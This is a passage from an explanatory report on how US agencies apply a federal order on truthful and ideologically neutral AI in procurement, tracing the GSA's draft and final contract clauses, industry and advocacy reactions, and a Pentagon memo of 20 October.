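Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. That overstates the case against the truth-seeking principle, because an agency can test a model on questions with known answers, as Huang and colleagues did, whatever the model's internal mechanism. The objection is stronger against the neutrality principle, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to test neutrality against.

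The agencies have applied the order unevenly. Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause copied both of the order's principles and went further in two ways. It covered AI systems in general, which would include image generators. The order allows intentional ideological judgments that users request or can see, but the clause banned these too, so disclosure would no longer have been a defence. The clause also let the government test a system at any time on benchmarks that it did not have to reveal.

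Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued a much milder version around the start of October, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The new version drops the list of principles, but contractors must still provide documents about those principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

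The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for such pressure but doesn't eliminate it.

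The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that states that compliance is mandatory and provides model contract language for enforcing the principles. Buyers may adapt that language to each purchase's purpose. A military recruiter ordering posters could therefore specify whether the soldiers in them should reflect the current force or the recruits the military hopes to attract. The vendor would then not have to guess which an official will consider neutral.
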